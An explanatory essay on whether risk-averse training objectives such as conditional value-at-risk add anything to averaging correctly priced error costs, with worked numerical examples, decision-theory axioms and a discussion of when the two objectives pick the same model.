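# Does risk aversion belong in a training objective once error costs are specified?

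## What are the two objectives, and what is in dispute?

Engineers train a machine-learning model by adjusting its parameters to lower a single number, the training objective. The usual objective is the average cost of the model's errors per training example. A risk-averse objective gives extra weight to the most costly outcomes, so a model with rare but very costly errors scores badly even if its average cost is low. The main example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst share of outcomes.

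The two objectives can favour different models, and people disagree about what this means when developers have already assigned a cost to every kind of error. One view is that these costs, if correct, already reflect how bad a catastrophe is, so giving the worst outcomes extra weight counts the same harm twice. The opposing view is that an average is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it, and that CVaR offers some protection when those probabilities are wrong. The dispute matters for AI safety because many of the failures that worry people in that field are rare and severe.

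### Expected cost

An error cost is a number that measures how bad an error is compared with others. Suppose a minor error costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 10,000, and a developer has to choose between two models for the same job. Model B makes ten times as many minor errors as Model A but causes a tenth as many catastrophes. Each model's expected cost is the sum of its possible outcomes' costs, each multiplied by its probability.

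| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors (cost 1) | 2% of cases | 20% of cases |
| Catastrophes (cost 10,000) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected cost from minor errors | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Expected cost from catastrophes | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Expected cost in total | 0.12 | 0.21 |

By this measure A is the better model. Over a million cases, A makes on average 20,000 minor errors and causes 10 catastrophes, for a total cost of 120,000. B makes 200,000 minor errors and causes one catastrophe, for a total cost of 210,000. Choosing A therefore means accepting nine more catastrophes to avoid 180,000 minor errors. At the specified costs, the extra catastrophes add 90,000 and the avoided minor errors save 180,000.

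A developer cannot calculate the expected cost exactly, because they have only a sample of cases and not the full distribution that a model will meet. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss over that sample, with each of N training examples counting for 1/N. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) explains that the theoretical basis of ERM is stochastic programming, which looks for the decision that performs best in expectation. Beale and Dantzig independently introduced this branch of optimisation in 1955.

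### Value-at-risk and CVaR

A tail objective needs a tail fraction α, the share of outcomes that count as the worst. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold at which that share begins, or more exactly, the smallest number that losses exceed with probability at most α. At α = 1%, Model A's VaR is 1, because A makes some error in about 2% of cases but a catastrophic one in far fewer than 1%. Model B's VaR is also 1.

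So VaR does not distinguish the two models, and A's catastrophe rate could rise a hundredfold without changing A's VaR. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, list this among VaR's serious deficiencies, since it can miss very large losses beyond the threshold. In *Expected Shortfall* (2001), Acerbi and Tasche note that VaR is the *minimum* loss in the worst α of cases, and argue that it is more natural to ask for the *expected* loss in those cases. That expected loss is CVaR, which they call expected shortfall.

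The worst 1% of a million cases is 10,000 cases. For A, these are 10 catastrophes and 9,990 minor errors, which cost 109,990 in total, or about 11.0 per case. For B, they are one catastrophe and 9,999 minor errors, which cost 19,999 in total, or about 2.0 per case. CVaR at 1% therefore reverses the ranking, with B's average cost less than a fifth of A's.

CVaR here is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. Many texts describe it as the average of all losses at or above VaR, which is right when losses vary continuously, but here they take only a few values. A makes 20,010 errors per million cases, all at or above its VaR of 1. Averaging over all of them gives 6.0, while averaging over the worst 1% of cases gives 11.0. For B, the same mistake gives 1.05. Acerbi and Tasche's definition corrects for this by subtracting the losses equal to VaR that do not fit into the tail. The correction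 matters for any system whose errors take only a few loss values.

The tail fraction α also determines how much CVaR differs from the expected cost. At α = 1, the tail contains every outcome, so the two are equal. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the largest possible cost.

### Two formulas for one number

Sorting outcomes and averaging the worst of them is easy to understand but awkward to optimise, because the set of worst outcomes changes whenever the model does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids the sorting:

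CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / α }

Here L is the loss, E is the expectation, t is a trial threshold and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. (Rockafellar and Uryasev state their results in terms of β = 1 − α, and assume continuous losses for simplicity. The formula holds without that assumption, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes.)

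Take ten equally likely losses: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 23. Their average is 5. At α = 20% the tail holds the two largest, so CVaR is (10 + 23)/2 = 16.5. The formula reaches the same number by trying out thresholds:

| Threshold t | Average excess over t | t + excess / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 16.5 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 19.0 |
| 23 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

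Every threshold from 6 to 10 gives the minimum, and the lowest, 6, is the VaR. This agrees with Rockafellar and Uryasev's theorem that one minimisation yields both measures. They also proved that one can search for the best decision and threshold at the same time. A machine learning developer can therefore train on a modified loss, max(0, L − t), while adjusting t alongside the model's parameters. Examples with losses below t then do not affect the parameters.

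The second formula, the dual form, contains no threshold. It replaces the original distribution P with others:

CVaR_α(L) = the largest E_Q[L] over all distributions Q with dQ/dP ≤ 1/α

The density ratio dQ/dP is how many times more probable an outcome is under Q than under P. Q may make any outcome less probable, or remove it, but may not multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) calls the result an "adversarially reweighted expectation". It is as if an opponent saw the model's losses and shifted probability towards the worst of them, up to that limit.

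In the list of ten losses, each outcome starts with probability 0.1. At α = 20%, the cap is a factor of 5, so no outcome's probability may exceed 0.5. The opponent puts 0.5 on the loss of 23 and 0.5 on the loss of 10, and the expected loss is again 16.5. The results also match when the tail includes only part of an outcome. At α = 25%, the tail holds two and a half outcomes, and the cap is a factor of 4. The opponent puts 0.4 on the loss of 23, 0.4 on the loss of 10 and the remaining 0.2 on the loss of 6, for an expected loss of 14.4. The first formula, with t = 6, also gives 6 + 2.1/0.25 = 14.4.

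The two formulas always give the same value. For any threshold t and any permitted Q, E_Q[L] = t + E_Q[L − t]. This is at most t + E_Q[(L − t)₊], since replacing negative values with zero cannot lower an average. Because Q multiplies no probability by more than 1/α, that is at most t + E[(L − t)₊]/α. So no reweighted average can exceed the value of the first formula's expression at any t. The two are equal when t is the VaR and Q places all its weight on the worst fraction α of outcomes.

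At α = 1%, the dual form lets the opponent multiply probabilities by up to 100. For Model A, the catastrophe rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and every other case becomes a minor error, so the expected cost is 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 1, or about 11.0. For Model B, the catastrophe rate rises to 1 in 10,000, every other case again becomes a minor error, and the expected cost is about 2.0. The figure of 11.0 is both the average cost over A's worst 1% of cases and A's ordinary expected cost under the opponent's much less favorable probabilities.

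The dual form makes CVaR training a special case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which chooses the model whose expected cost is lowest under the worst distribution in a stated set. It also suggests a training method, which *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2020) sets up as a game between a learner that updates the model and a sampler that chooses the training examples. The sampler starts by drawing all examples equally often and gradually shifts towards those with high losses, as far as the cap allows.

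### Where the tools come from

Banks and their regulators adopted VaR first. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) challenged it in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. They proposed four properties, stated here for losses, that a sound measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. A position that never loses more than another must not count as riskier. Doubling every loss must double the risk. Adding the same loss to every outcome must raise the risk by exactly that amount. The risk of two positions together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

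VaR fails the last test. If two faults each cause a loss of 1, each occur in 0.8% of cases and never occur together, then at α = 1% each has a VaR of 0, because its probability is below 1%. One or the other occurs in 1.6% of cases, so the pair has a VaR of 1, which is more than the sum of the separate VaRs. CVaR is 0.8 for each fault and 1.0 for the pair, which is less than the sum. Rockafellar and Uryasev's follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, established that CVaR is coherent even when losses come in discrete steps, as they do with finite samples.

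Artzner, Delbaen and their co-authors showed that, under a technical continuity condition, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues describe this result as a direct link to DRO. The dual form of CVaR is one example, and other coherent measures use different sets of distributions.

Machine-learning researchers at first used CVaR without calling it that. Curi and colleagues point out that a support vector machine that Schölkopf and co-authors proposed in 2000 amounts to minimising the CVaR of its loss, a connection others made only in 2016. Fan and co-authors' 2017 "top-k" loss averages the k largest of the N losses in the training set, which equals CVaR at α = k/N. Later work applied CVaR by name to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, and to fairness between groups of people.

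### Two readings of the disagreement

Expected cost ranks A first, while CVaR at 1% ranks B first. These rankings are not in dispute, but they don't explain why a developer who had carefully specified the error costs would follow the CVaR ranking.

On the risk-attitude reading, the developer accepts every figure in the table and still wants B. B's average cost is 0.09 higher per case, but the developer is willing to accept that increase for less exposure in the worst 1% of cases. This is a preference about how costs are spread over outcomes, in addition to what the error costs and probabilities already express. The expected-utility theorem addresses whether a rational chooser with correct error costs can have such a preference.

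On the hedge reading, the developer is risk-neutral and would minimise expected cost, but does not trust the figure of 1 in 100,000. A small error in that figure could change which model has the lower expected cost. If A's true catastrophe rate were 2 in 100,000 and B's were as stated, A's expected cost would be 0.22, which is higher than B's. The developer is worried about ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right, and the cap of 1/α represents how wrong they might be.

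Both readings have long appeared in the technical literature, often within the same paper. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, present CVaR as a measure of risk sensitivity and then prove that it is also the expected cost under worst-case modelling errors. Their result concerns sequential decisions in which an opponent may distort the probabilities at each step, as long as the product of the distortions does not exceed 1/α. At α = 1%, the opponent could make one bad outcome a hundred times as likely, or two successive bad outcomes ten times as likely each, but could not apply the hundredfold distortion at every step. Curi and colleagues use "risk-averse" in their title, but they too interpret CVaR as protection against a shift in the data.

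Other papers distinguish risk aversion from aversion to uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In the theory of preferences that Föllmer and Weber survey, risk aversion comes from the curve of a utility function, where each further loss reduces utility more than the last, whereas a coherent risk measure captures aversion to uncertainty about the probabilities. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) likewise first considers a risk-averse agent who knows the probabilities, then treats unknown probabilities as a separate problem with its own remedies.

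*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), by Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, separates risk aversion from ambiguity aversion most explicitly. It uses CVaR to guard against bad outcomes once a distribution is fixed, and a set of plausible distributions drawn from the training data to guard against having the wrong distribution. The two can be adjusted separately. With the tail fraction at 1 and a wide set of distributions, the method is averse to ambiguity but neutral about risk. With a single distribution and a small tail fraction, it is plain CVaR.

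One of their examples shows how the choice of objective changes the probabilities a trained model reports. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 80% and 20%, and a classifier receives a logarithmic penalty, which grows as the probability it gave to the correct class shrinks. Minimising the average penalty leads it to report 80% and 20%. If only the part of the penalty above a threshold of 0.5 counts, the best report is about 61% and 39%, because raising the likely class beyond 61% brings no further benefit when that class is correct and sharply increases the penalty when it is not. This shift deliberately departs from the truth to limit the worst case if 80% is the true figure, but it may be a sensible allowance for error if 80% is only an estimate from limited data.

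The readings also differ in what would change the developer's mind. Suppose much more testing confirmed that A's catastrophe rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and B's is exactly 1 in 1,000,000. The developer should then switch to A on the hedge reading, but stay with B on the risk-attitude reading.

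## Why would correctly priced costs make average loss sufficient?

Suppose testing has confirmed the probabilities in the table and the developer still prefers Model B. According to expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, the developer must then regard a catastrophe as more than 10,000 times as bad as a minor error, so the number in the table is wrong. With the right number, average loss ranks B first without extra weight on the tail.

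### The axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem behind this reply in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each. Using Model A on one case is a lottery with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, a 2% chance of a minor error and otherwise no error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, gives four axioms for such preferences:

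- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: a chooser who prefers X to Y also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z, if Z has the same probability in both.

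The argument that follows depends mostly on the independence axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies the axioms to the goals that designers give AI systems, and it illustrates independence with a choice between two coins. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana. One coin gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails. The other has the same chance of heads, but gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. You should prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the chocolate is equally likely either way and so shouldn't affect your choice.

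Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the chooser always ranks lotteries by expected utility. An error cost is a utility with the sign reversed. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

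### Why a tail weight would count the harm twice

The theorem derives the costs from the developer's preferences rather than taking them as given. To price a minor error, the developer compares it with a small chance of a catastrophe and finds the chance at which the two are equally bad. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a catastrophe costs 10,000 times as much as a minor error. The figure of 10,000 therefore already reflects the developer's attitude to risk, because it depends on how small the chance of a catastrophe has to be before the developer will accept it in place of a minor error.

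The developer can replace every minor error in the table with the equally bad lottery. Independence allows this, since swapping one outcome for an equally good one cannot change the value of the whole. In a million cases, Model A's 20,000 minor errors are as bad as 2 catastrophes, which, added to the 10 it causes directly, makes 12. Model B's 200,000 minor errors are as bad as 20 catastrophes, which, added to the 1 it causes directly, makes 21. So using A on a single case is as bad as a 12 in a million chance of a catastrophe, and using B is as bad as a 21 in a million chance. A developer who accepts the equivalence between minor errors and lotteries but still wants B is choosing the larger chance of the same catastrophe.

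A more cautious developer might judge a minor error to be only as bad as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, which would set the cost of a catastrophe at 100,000. A's expected cost would then be 1.02 and B's 0.30, so minimizing average cost would select B. The two models tie when a catastrophe costs 20,000. Anyone who knows the probabilities and prefers B is in effect assigning a catastrophe a cost above 20,000.

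CVaR at 1% selects B without any such statement. If a catastrophe costs C, A's CVaR is 0.001C + 0.999 and B's is 0.0001C + 0.9999, so B's is lower whenever C is above 1. The developer's exact value for C doesn't affect the choice, as long as a catastrophe is worse than a minor error. Even if it were only twice as bad, CVaR would select B, which makes 180,000 more minor errors than A and 9 fewer catastrophes. This is because minor errors already fill the rest of the worst 1% for both models, so B's additional ones fall outside the tail.

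The double-counting argument is an objection to using CVaR to express risk aversion, but not to using it as a hedge against uncertain probabilities, because von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the probabilities are known.

### Extreme caution from a plain average

Minimizing expected cost can lead to very cautious decisions when errors have unequal costs. Its reputation for neglecting rare disasters would be deserved if the costs were all about equal. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out what minimizing expected cost implies for a classifier choosing between two labels.

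Take a monitor that estimates the probability p that an action is harmful, and then either flags the action or lets it through. Flagging a harmless action (a false positive) costs c_FP, and missing a harmful one (a false negative) costs c_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and letting the action through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

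p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With costs of 1 and 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. The monitor should flag an action even when it estimates a 99.98% chance that the action is harmless. For actions at the threshold, it raises 10,000 false alarms for every harmful action it stops. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate. The bank can make this decision without being risk-averse if it has a correct figure for what fraud costs.

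Suppose the developer multiplied the cost of a miss by another 100 as a precaution. The threshold would fall to about 1 in a million, and the monitor could raise up to a million false alarms for each harmful action it stopped. But the developer had said that 10,000 false alarms were exactly as bad as one miss. The developer should correct that figure if it was wrong, and otherwise leave out the factor of 100.

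Weighting the training examples is another way to account for costs. For a learner that classifies at a threshold of 0.5, Elkan proved that giving each harmless example a weight of 1/10,000 corresponds to the threshold above. Elkan recommended training on unweighted data and applying the threshold afterwards, because reweighting had little effect on the standard learning methods of the time. Elkan's weights depend only on the type of error, whereas under CVaR, a tail objective, the weight on an error also depends on how it compares with the model's other losses.

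### The argument does not need a long run

Another common defence of averages is that, by the law of large numbers, the average cost over many independent repetitions is very likely to be close to the expected cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* lists several objections to this defence. Many decisions happen only once or a few times. Repetitions may not be independent, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. And the law makes it only highly probable, not certain, that the average will settle near the expected cost.

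These objections matter a great deal for catastrophes, because the first one may end the series and leave no later good luck to offset it. But the argument from the axioms concerns a single choice. The comparison of 12 in a million with 21 in a million was about one case, and it would hold even if the developer planned to use the model once and then delete it. The finality of a catastrophe is a reason to give it a very high cost at the pricing stage.

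The argument works only if the axioms are requirements of rationality, which philosophers dispute. Most of the dispute relevant to CVaR is about the independence axiom.

### CVaR breaks the independence axiom

When α is one half, CVaR is the average cost over the worst half of outcomes. By this measure, a sure cost of 4 is better than an even chance of 7 or 0, because the worst half of the gamble is all sevens and its CVaR is therefore 7. Each option can then be mixed half-and-half with a cost of 0, for example by tossing a coin so that the cost becomes 0 on heads.

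| Option | CVaR at α = 1/2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sure cost of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Even chance of 7 or 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Half a chance of 0, otherwise the sure cost | 4 | 2 |
| Half a chance of 0, otherwise the gamble | 3.5 | 1.75 |

After mixing, the gamble has the lower CVaR. A cost of 7 now has a probability of only a quarter, so it fills half of the tail and zeros fill the rest, for an average of 3.5. The sure cost now has a probability of a half, so it still fills the whole tail. Independence rules out this reversal, because the same chance of a zero cost was added to both options. Mixing halves both expected costs, so the gamble's remains lower.

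In machine learning, datasets sometimes gain easy cases with zero loss, and this can change which model CVaR selects. Suppose one model has a loss of 4 on each of 1,000 hard cases, while another has a loss of 7 on half of them and 0 on the other half. CVaR with a tail fraction α of one half, which averages the loss over the worst half of cases, selects the steady model. Add 1,000 easy cases on which both models are perfect, and it selects the uneven one, although neither model's performance on the hard cases has changed. The developer could restore the original ranking by lowering α to a quarter. So a tail fraction means little unless one knows how many easy cases the data contain.

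Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR shows where the reversal comes from. If the threshold t is fixed, the average of (L − t)₊ is an ordinary expected cost that counts losses below t as zero, and it satisfies independence. In CVaR, however, t depends on the distribution, so the cost assigned to each error does too. Therefore, no fixed table of costs has an average that reproduces CVaR's ranking of all lotteries. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to conclude more generally that no objective can be equivalent to both an expected utility and a non-expected utility.

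Many safety proposals set a limit, such as "be as useful as possible while keeping expected harm below a cap". Bowling and colleagues show that this form of objective violates independence, as CVaR does. In their example, one option satisfies the limit and a more rewarding option does not, so the compliant one ranks higher. Mixing each half-and-half with the same third option brings both mixtures within the limit, and the mixture with the more rewarding option then ranks higher.

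### A plan that the same objective abandons

The numbers in the table also fit a decision in two steps. A coin is tossed. On heads nothing happens, and on tails the system must choose between a sure cost of 4 and an even chance of 7 or 0. Before the toss, planning to gamble on tails has a lower CVaR at one half than planning to take the sure cost (3.5 against 4). If the coin lands tails and the system applies the same CVaR to the remaining choice, the sure cost is now better (4 against 7). The system then drops its plan, even though the plan already allowed for the coin landing tails.

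Before the toss, the system would accept an extra loss of up to 0.5, whatever the outcome, to prevent itself from choosing later. It would also turn down free information. If it has to commit before seeing the coin, it gambles, at a CVaR of 3.5. If it is offered a look at the coin first, it can foresee that it would then take the sure loss, at a CVaR of 4, so it is better off not looking. This is awkward in a safety objective, since developers generally want more test results before they commit.

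This ranking violates time consistency, which roughly requires that if one option is at least as good as another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, it is at least as good today. On heads the two plans are equal and on tails the sure cost is better, yet today the gamble ranks higher. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026), a paper on financial market making, describes a standard counterexample of this form and notes that CVaR violates time consistency at every fixed tail fraction below 1. The problem was already known for risk measures in general, as *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) observes that reapplying a one-period measure at each stage typically violates time consistency.

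*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes two common repairs. One is to evaluate risk once, at the start, and hold the system to the resulting plan. This amounts to changing the tail fraction along the way. In the coin example, the tails branch is the entire worst half of outcomes, so after tails the system should average over everything that can still happen. Its tail fraction rises from one half to 1, and it minimises plain expected cost from then on.

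The other repair is to nest the measure, computing the CVaR at each step from the CVaR at the next. The system then chooses the sure cost both before and after the toss. But the gamble's nested CVaR is 7, although a cost of 7 has a probability of only a quarter. After ten such steps, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024 would count as certain. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* gives an example in which nested CVaR at 10% leads to choosing a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

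Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, report the same trade-off in reinforcement learning. Nested objectives are convenient to compute but often produce overly conservative behaviour. Optimising the CVaR of a whole run captures the tail that people care about, but the best action then generally depends on earlier events in the run. The usual solution is to have the system track the reward it has accumulated.

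This problem is greater for a system that replans as it acts, or for a team that retrains on part of its data using the same tail fraction as before, than for a developer who trains a classifier once and freezes it. Freezing the classifier commits the developer to the original plan.

### Is risk attitude separate from utility?

Some economists and philosophers accept everything so far and conclude that independence is the problem. Their best-known evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

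| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10% | – | 90% |
| L2 | – | 11% | 89% |
| L3 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| L4 | – | 100% | – |

Most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Both preferences seem sensible, because L1 offers a much larger prize for a slightly smaller chance of winning, while L4 removes any chance of going home with nothing. But no utilities fit both. If u(x) is the utility of x, preferring L1 to L2 means that 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) is greater than 0.11 u($1m), and preferring L4 to L3 means that it is smaller. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays nothing in L1 and L2 and $1 million in L3 and L4. Under the independence axiom, that shared part should not matter. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and counts this against the view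 that maximising expected reward can express every goal.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the fullest case that people with such preferences may be rational. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she compares two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected-utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second $50 less than the first. This is true of Alice, but Buchak argues that it misdescribes Bob.

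Buchak's explanation is that practical reasoning involves more than deciding how good each outcome is and how likely. One must also decide how far to put up with a worse result in exchange for a chance of a better one, and two people with the same aims and beliefs may settle this differently. In risk-weighted expected utility, a function r expresses that decision. With the outcomes in order from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), the value of a gamble is

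u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)]

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The formula starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less than their probability, and the Allais preferences become possible. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, L1 is worth 0.020 and L2 0.012, while L4 is worth 1 and L3 0.990.

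An earlier alternative is closer to CVaR. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, kept the idea of independence but applied it to mixing payments instead of mixing probabilities. Cai, Li and Mao (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization under Distorted Expectations*, explain the sense in which this theory is dual to expected utility. Expected utility transforms the outcomes and leaves the probabilities alone, while Yaari's theory leaves the outcomes alone and transforms the probabilities. They list CVaR among the measures of this kind. For losses that are never negative,

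CVaR_α(L) = ∫₀^∞ min(1, P(L > x) / α) dx

so CVaR divides the probability of exceeding each loss level by α, up to a maximum of 1.

If Yaari and Buchak are right, a list of error costs does not determine which model to prefer, because two developers could agree on every cost but differ in their attitude to risk. In that case, a developer who picked B would not be making a mistake.

### The expected-utility answer

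One reply from defenders of expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing from L3 means having given up a certain million, and the regret makes it worse than getting nothing from L1. Once "nothing, with regret" has its own utility, the Allais preferences no longer conflict with independence. Similarly, a developer who thinks a disaster is worse when a safer model was available can give that disaster a higher cost. Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility records the main worry about this strategy, that the axioms no longer exclude anything if one may always redescribe the outcomes.

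Alaoui and Penta (2025) show in *What's in a u?* that the utility function can combine two separate parts, one for how much a person values each amount when there is no risk and one for the person's attitude to risk. This challenges the claim that utility cannot distinguish Alice from Bob. Yaari had written that under expected utility the attitudes to risk and to wealth are "forever bonded together". Under Alaoui and Penta's assumptions, the risk part is either linear or exponential. Bob's caution can therefore be included in his utilities without violating independence.

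A developer can apply this by converting harm into cost before averaging. Suppose harm h has a cost of (e^(0.1h) − 1)/0.1. A sure harm of 4 then costs 4.92, and an even chance of 7 or 0 has an expected cost of 5.07, so the sure harm is better, as it was under CVaR. If each option has only a half chance of occurring, with zero harm otherwise, the expected costs fall to 2.46 and 2.53. The order stays the same, so the developer keeps the caution and avoids both the reversal and the abandoned plan.

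The weakness of this solution is that it exaggerates large harms. At the same setting, a harm of 100 would count as about 220,000. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that generalizes this objection. Under expected utility with diminishing returns to money, someone who at every level of wealth turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Using the curve of a utility function to explain caution about small stakes therefore implies absurd caution about large ones. Defenders can reply that people should not be so cautious about small stakes, and I find no reason why a system that makes millions of minor errors should be.

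The last reply is that rejecting independence leads to the behaviour in the coin example. According to the encyclopedia entry, inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed worry about theories like Buchak's, and Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that people who depart from expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or judge a choice by more than its consequences. Defenders of these theories can accept the second option and say that a person should stick to a good plan. This is a respectable position, but it means no longer deciding at each point based only on what can still happen.

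None of these replies has settled the debate, but a developer need not wait for it to be settled, because Buchak's theory has limited implications for CVaR even if it is right. The theory permits risk aversion without requiring it, so it could make a tail weight permissible but could not show that a developer ought to use one. CVaR is also an extreme case. In Buchak's formula it corresponds to an r that is zero for all probabilities up to 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1, so when α is 1%, improvements confined to the best 99% of cases count for nothing. The milder r(p) = p² still ranks A ahead of B, with risk-weighted costs of 0.24 and 0.38, and the ranking does not change until the exponent reaches about 8. CVaR also fails to account for the Allais preferences, because it never strictly favours both L1 and L4, whatever the utilities and the tail fraction.

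The double-counting argument also partly holds under Buchak's own theory, depending on how the developer set the costs. Suppose a developer with r(p) = p² thinks a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as a minor error, and sets its cost by finding what chance of a catastrophe seems as bad as a certain minor error. That chance is about 1 in 20,000, so the table will show a cost of 20,000. This cost already includes the developer's caution, and applying r or a tail weight to it would count that caution twice. There is room for a separate attitude to risk only if the costs measure severity alone.

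### What a correct price has to include

"Correctly priced" is thus a demanding condition. Costs must be measured in utility, which amounts of money or numbers of deaths do not automatically reflect. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a sum that matters greatly to a pauper may matter little to a rich person. Similarly, a developer who regards one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each must give it more than 1,000 times the cost of a single-death accident. Counting only deaths would omit that judgement, and a tail objective might then seem to correct a flaw in averaging when the costs were wrong.

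Error costs must also show how much worse one error is than another, not only which is worse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With utilities of 10 for staying dry without it, 5 for carrying it and 0 for getting wet, taking it has the higher expected utility (5 against 4). With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving it has the higher expected utility (4.4 against 4). A developer therefore cannot use severity ratings from 1 to 5, which establish only an order, to determine which model has the lower expected cost. Scores from a learned model have the same problem, among others.

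All the costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a widely used dataset on German loan applicants, where refusing a good customer costs 1, approving a bad one costs 5, and both correct decisions cost 0. The 1 is profit the bank failed to make, while the 5 is money it lost. If a bank approves one good customer and one bad one, and refuses one of each, it gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. A bank that approved four good customers would gain 4, so the difference between the two banks is 8. Under the dataset's costs, their totals are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

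Finally, average loss adds up the costs of separate errors, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms do not justify. Their theorem assigns a utility to each complete outcome, such as a year of a system's operation with all its errors. It does not imply that two errors in that year are twice as bad as one. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) showed that utility is a plain sum of rewards only if preferences satisfy a further constraint. Bowling and colleagues use a fifth axiom for this purpose, which in its simplest form requires that the chooser not care which of two equally likely histories a given event is added to. A minor error would then be just as bad in a year that already contained a catastrophe as in a year that had gone well. Where that is false, as it may be for errors that occur together, adding up the costs gives the wrong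 total even if each error is priced perfectly.

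## When do the two objectives choose the same model?

The argument about risk attitudes matters in practice only if minimising expected cost and minimising CVaR produce different models. In several common situations they produce the same model, and a developer can often check for this before choosing an objective.

### Errors rarer than the tail fraction

Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, that no cost is negative, and that a model makes errors of any kind in at most a fraction α of cases. The worst α of cases then includes every error, and correct decisions fill any room that is left. All of the model's cost falls inside the tail, so averaging over the tail just divides the same total by a smaller number of cases:

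CVaR_α(L) = E[L] / α

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* proves this with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which defines CVaR as the minimum of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α over all thresholds t. At t = 0, the expression equals E[L]/α. Raising the threshold by s adds s to the first term and reduces the second by at most s × P(L > 0)/α. If errors occur in at most α of cases, that reduction is no larger than s, so no higher threshold gives a lower value. A threshold below zero gives a higher value, so CVaR equals E[L]/α.

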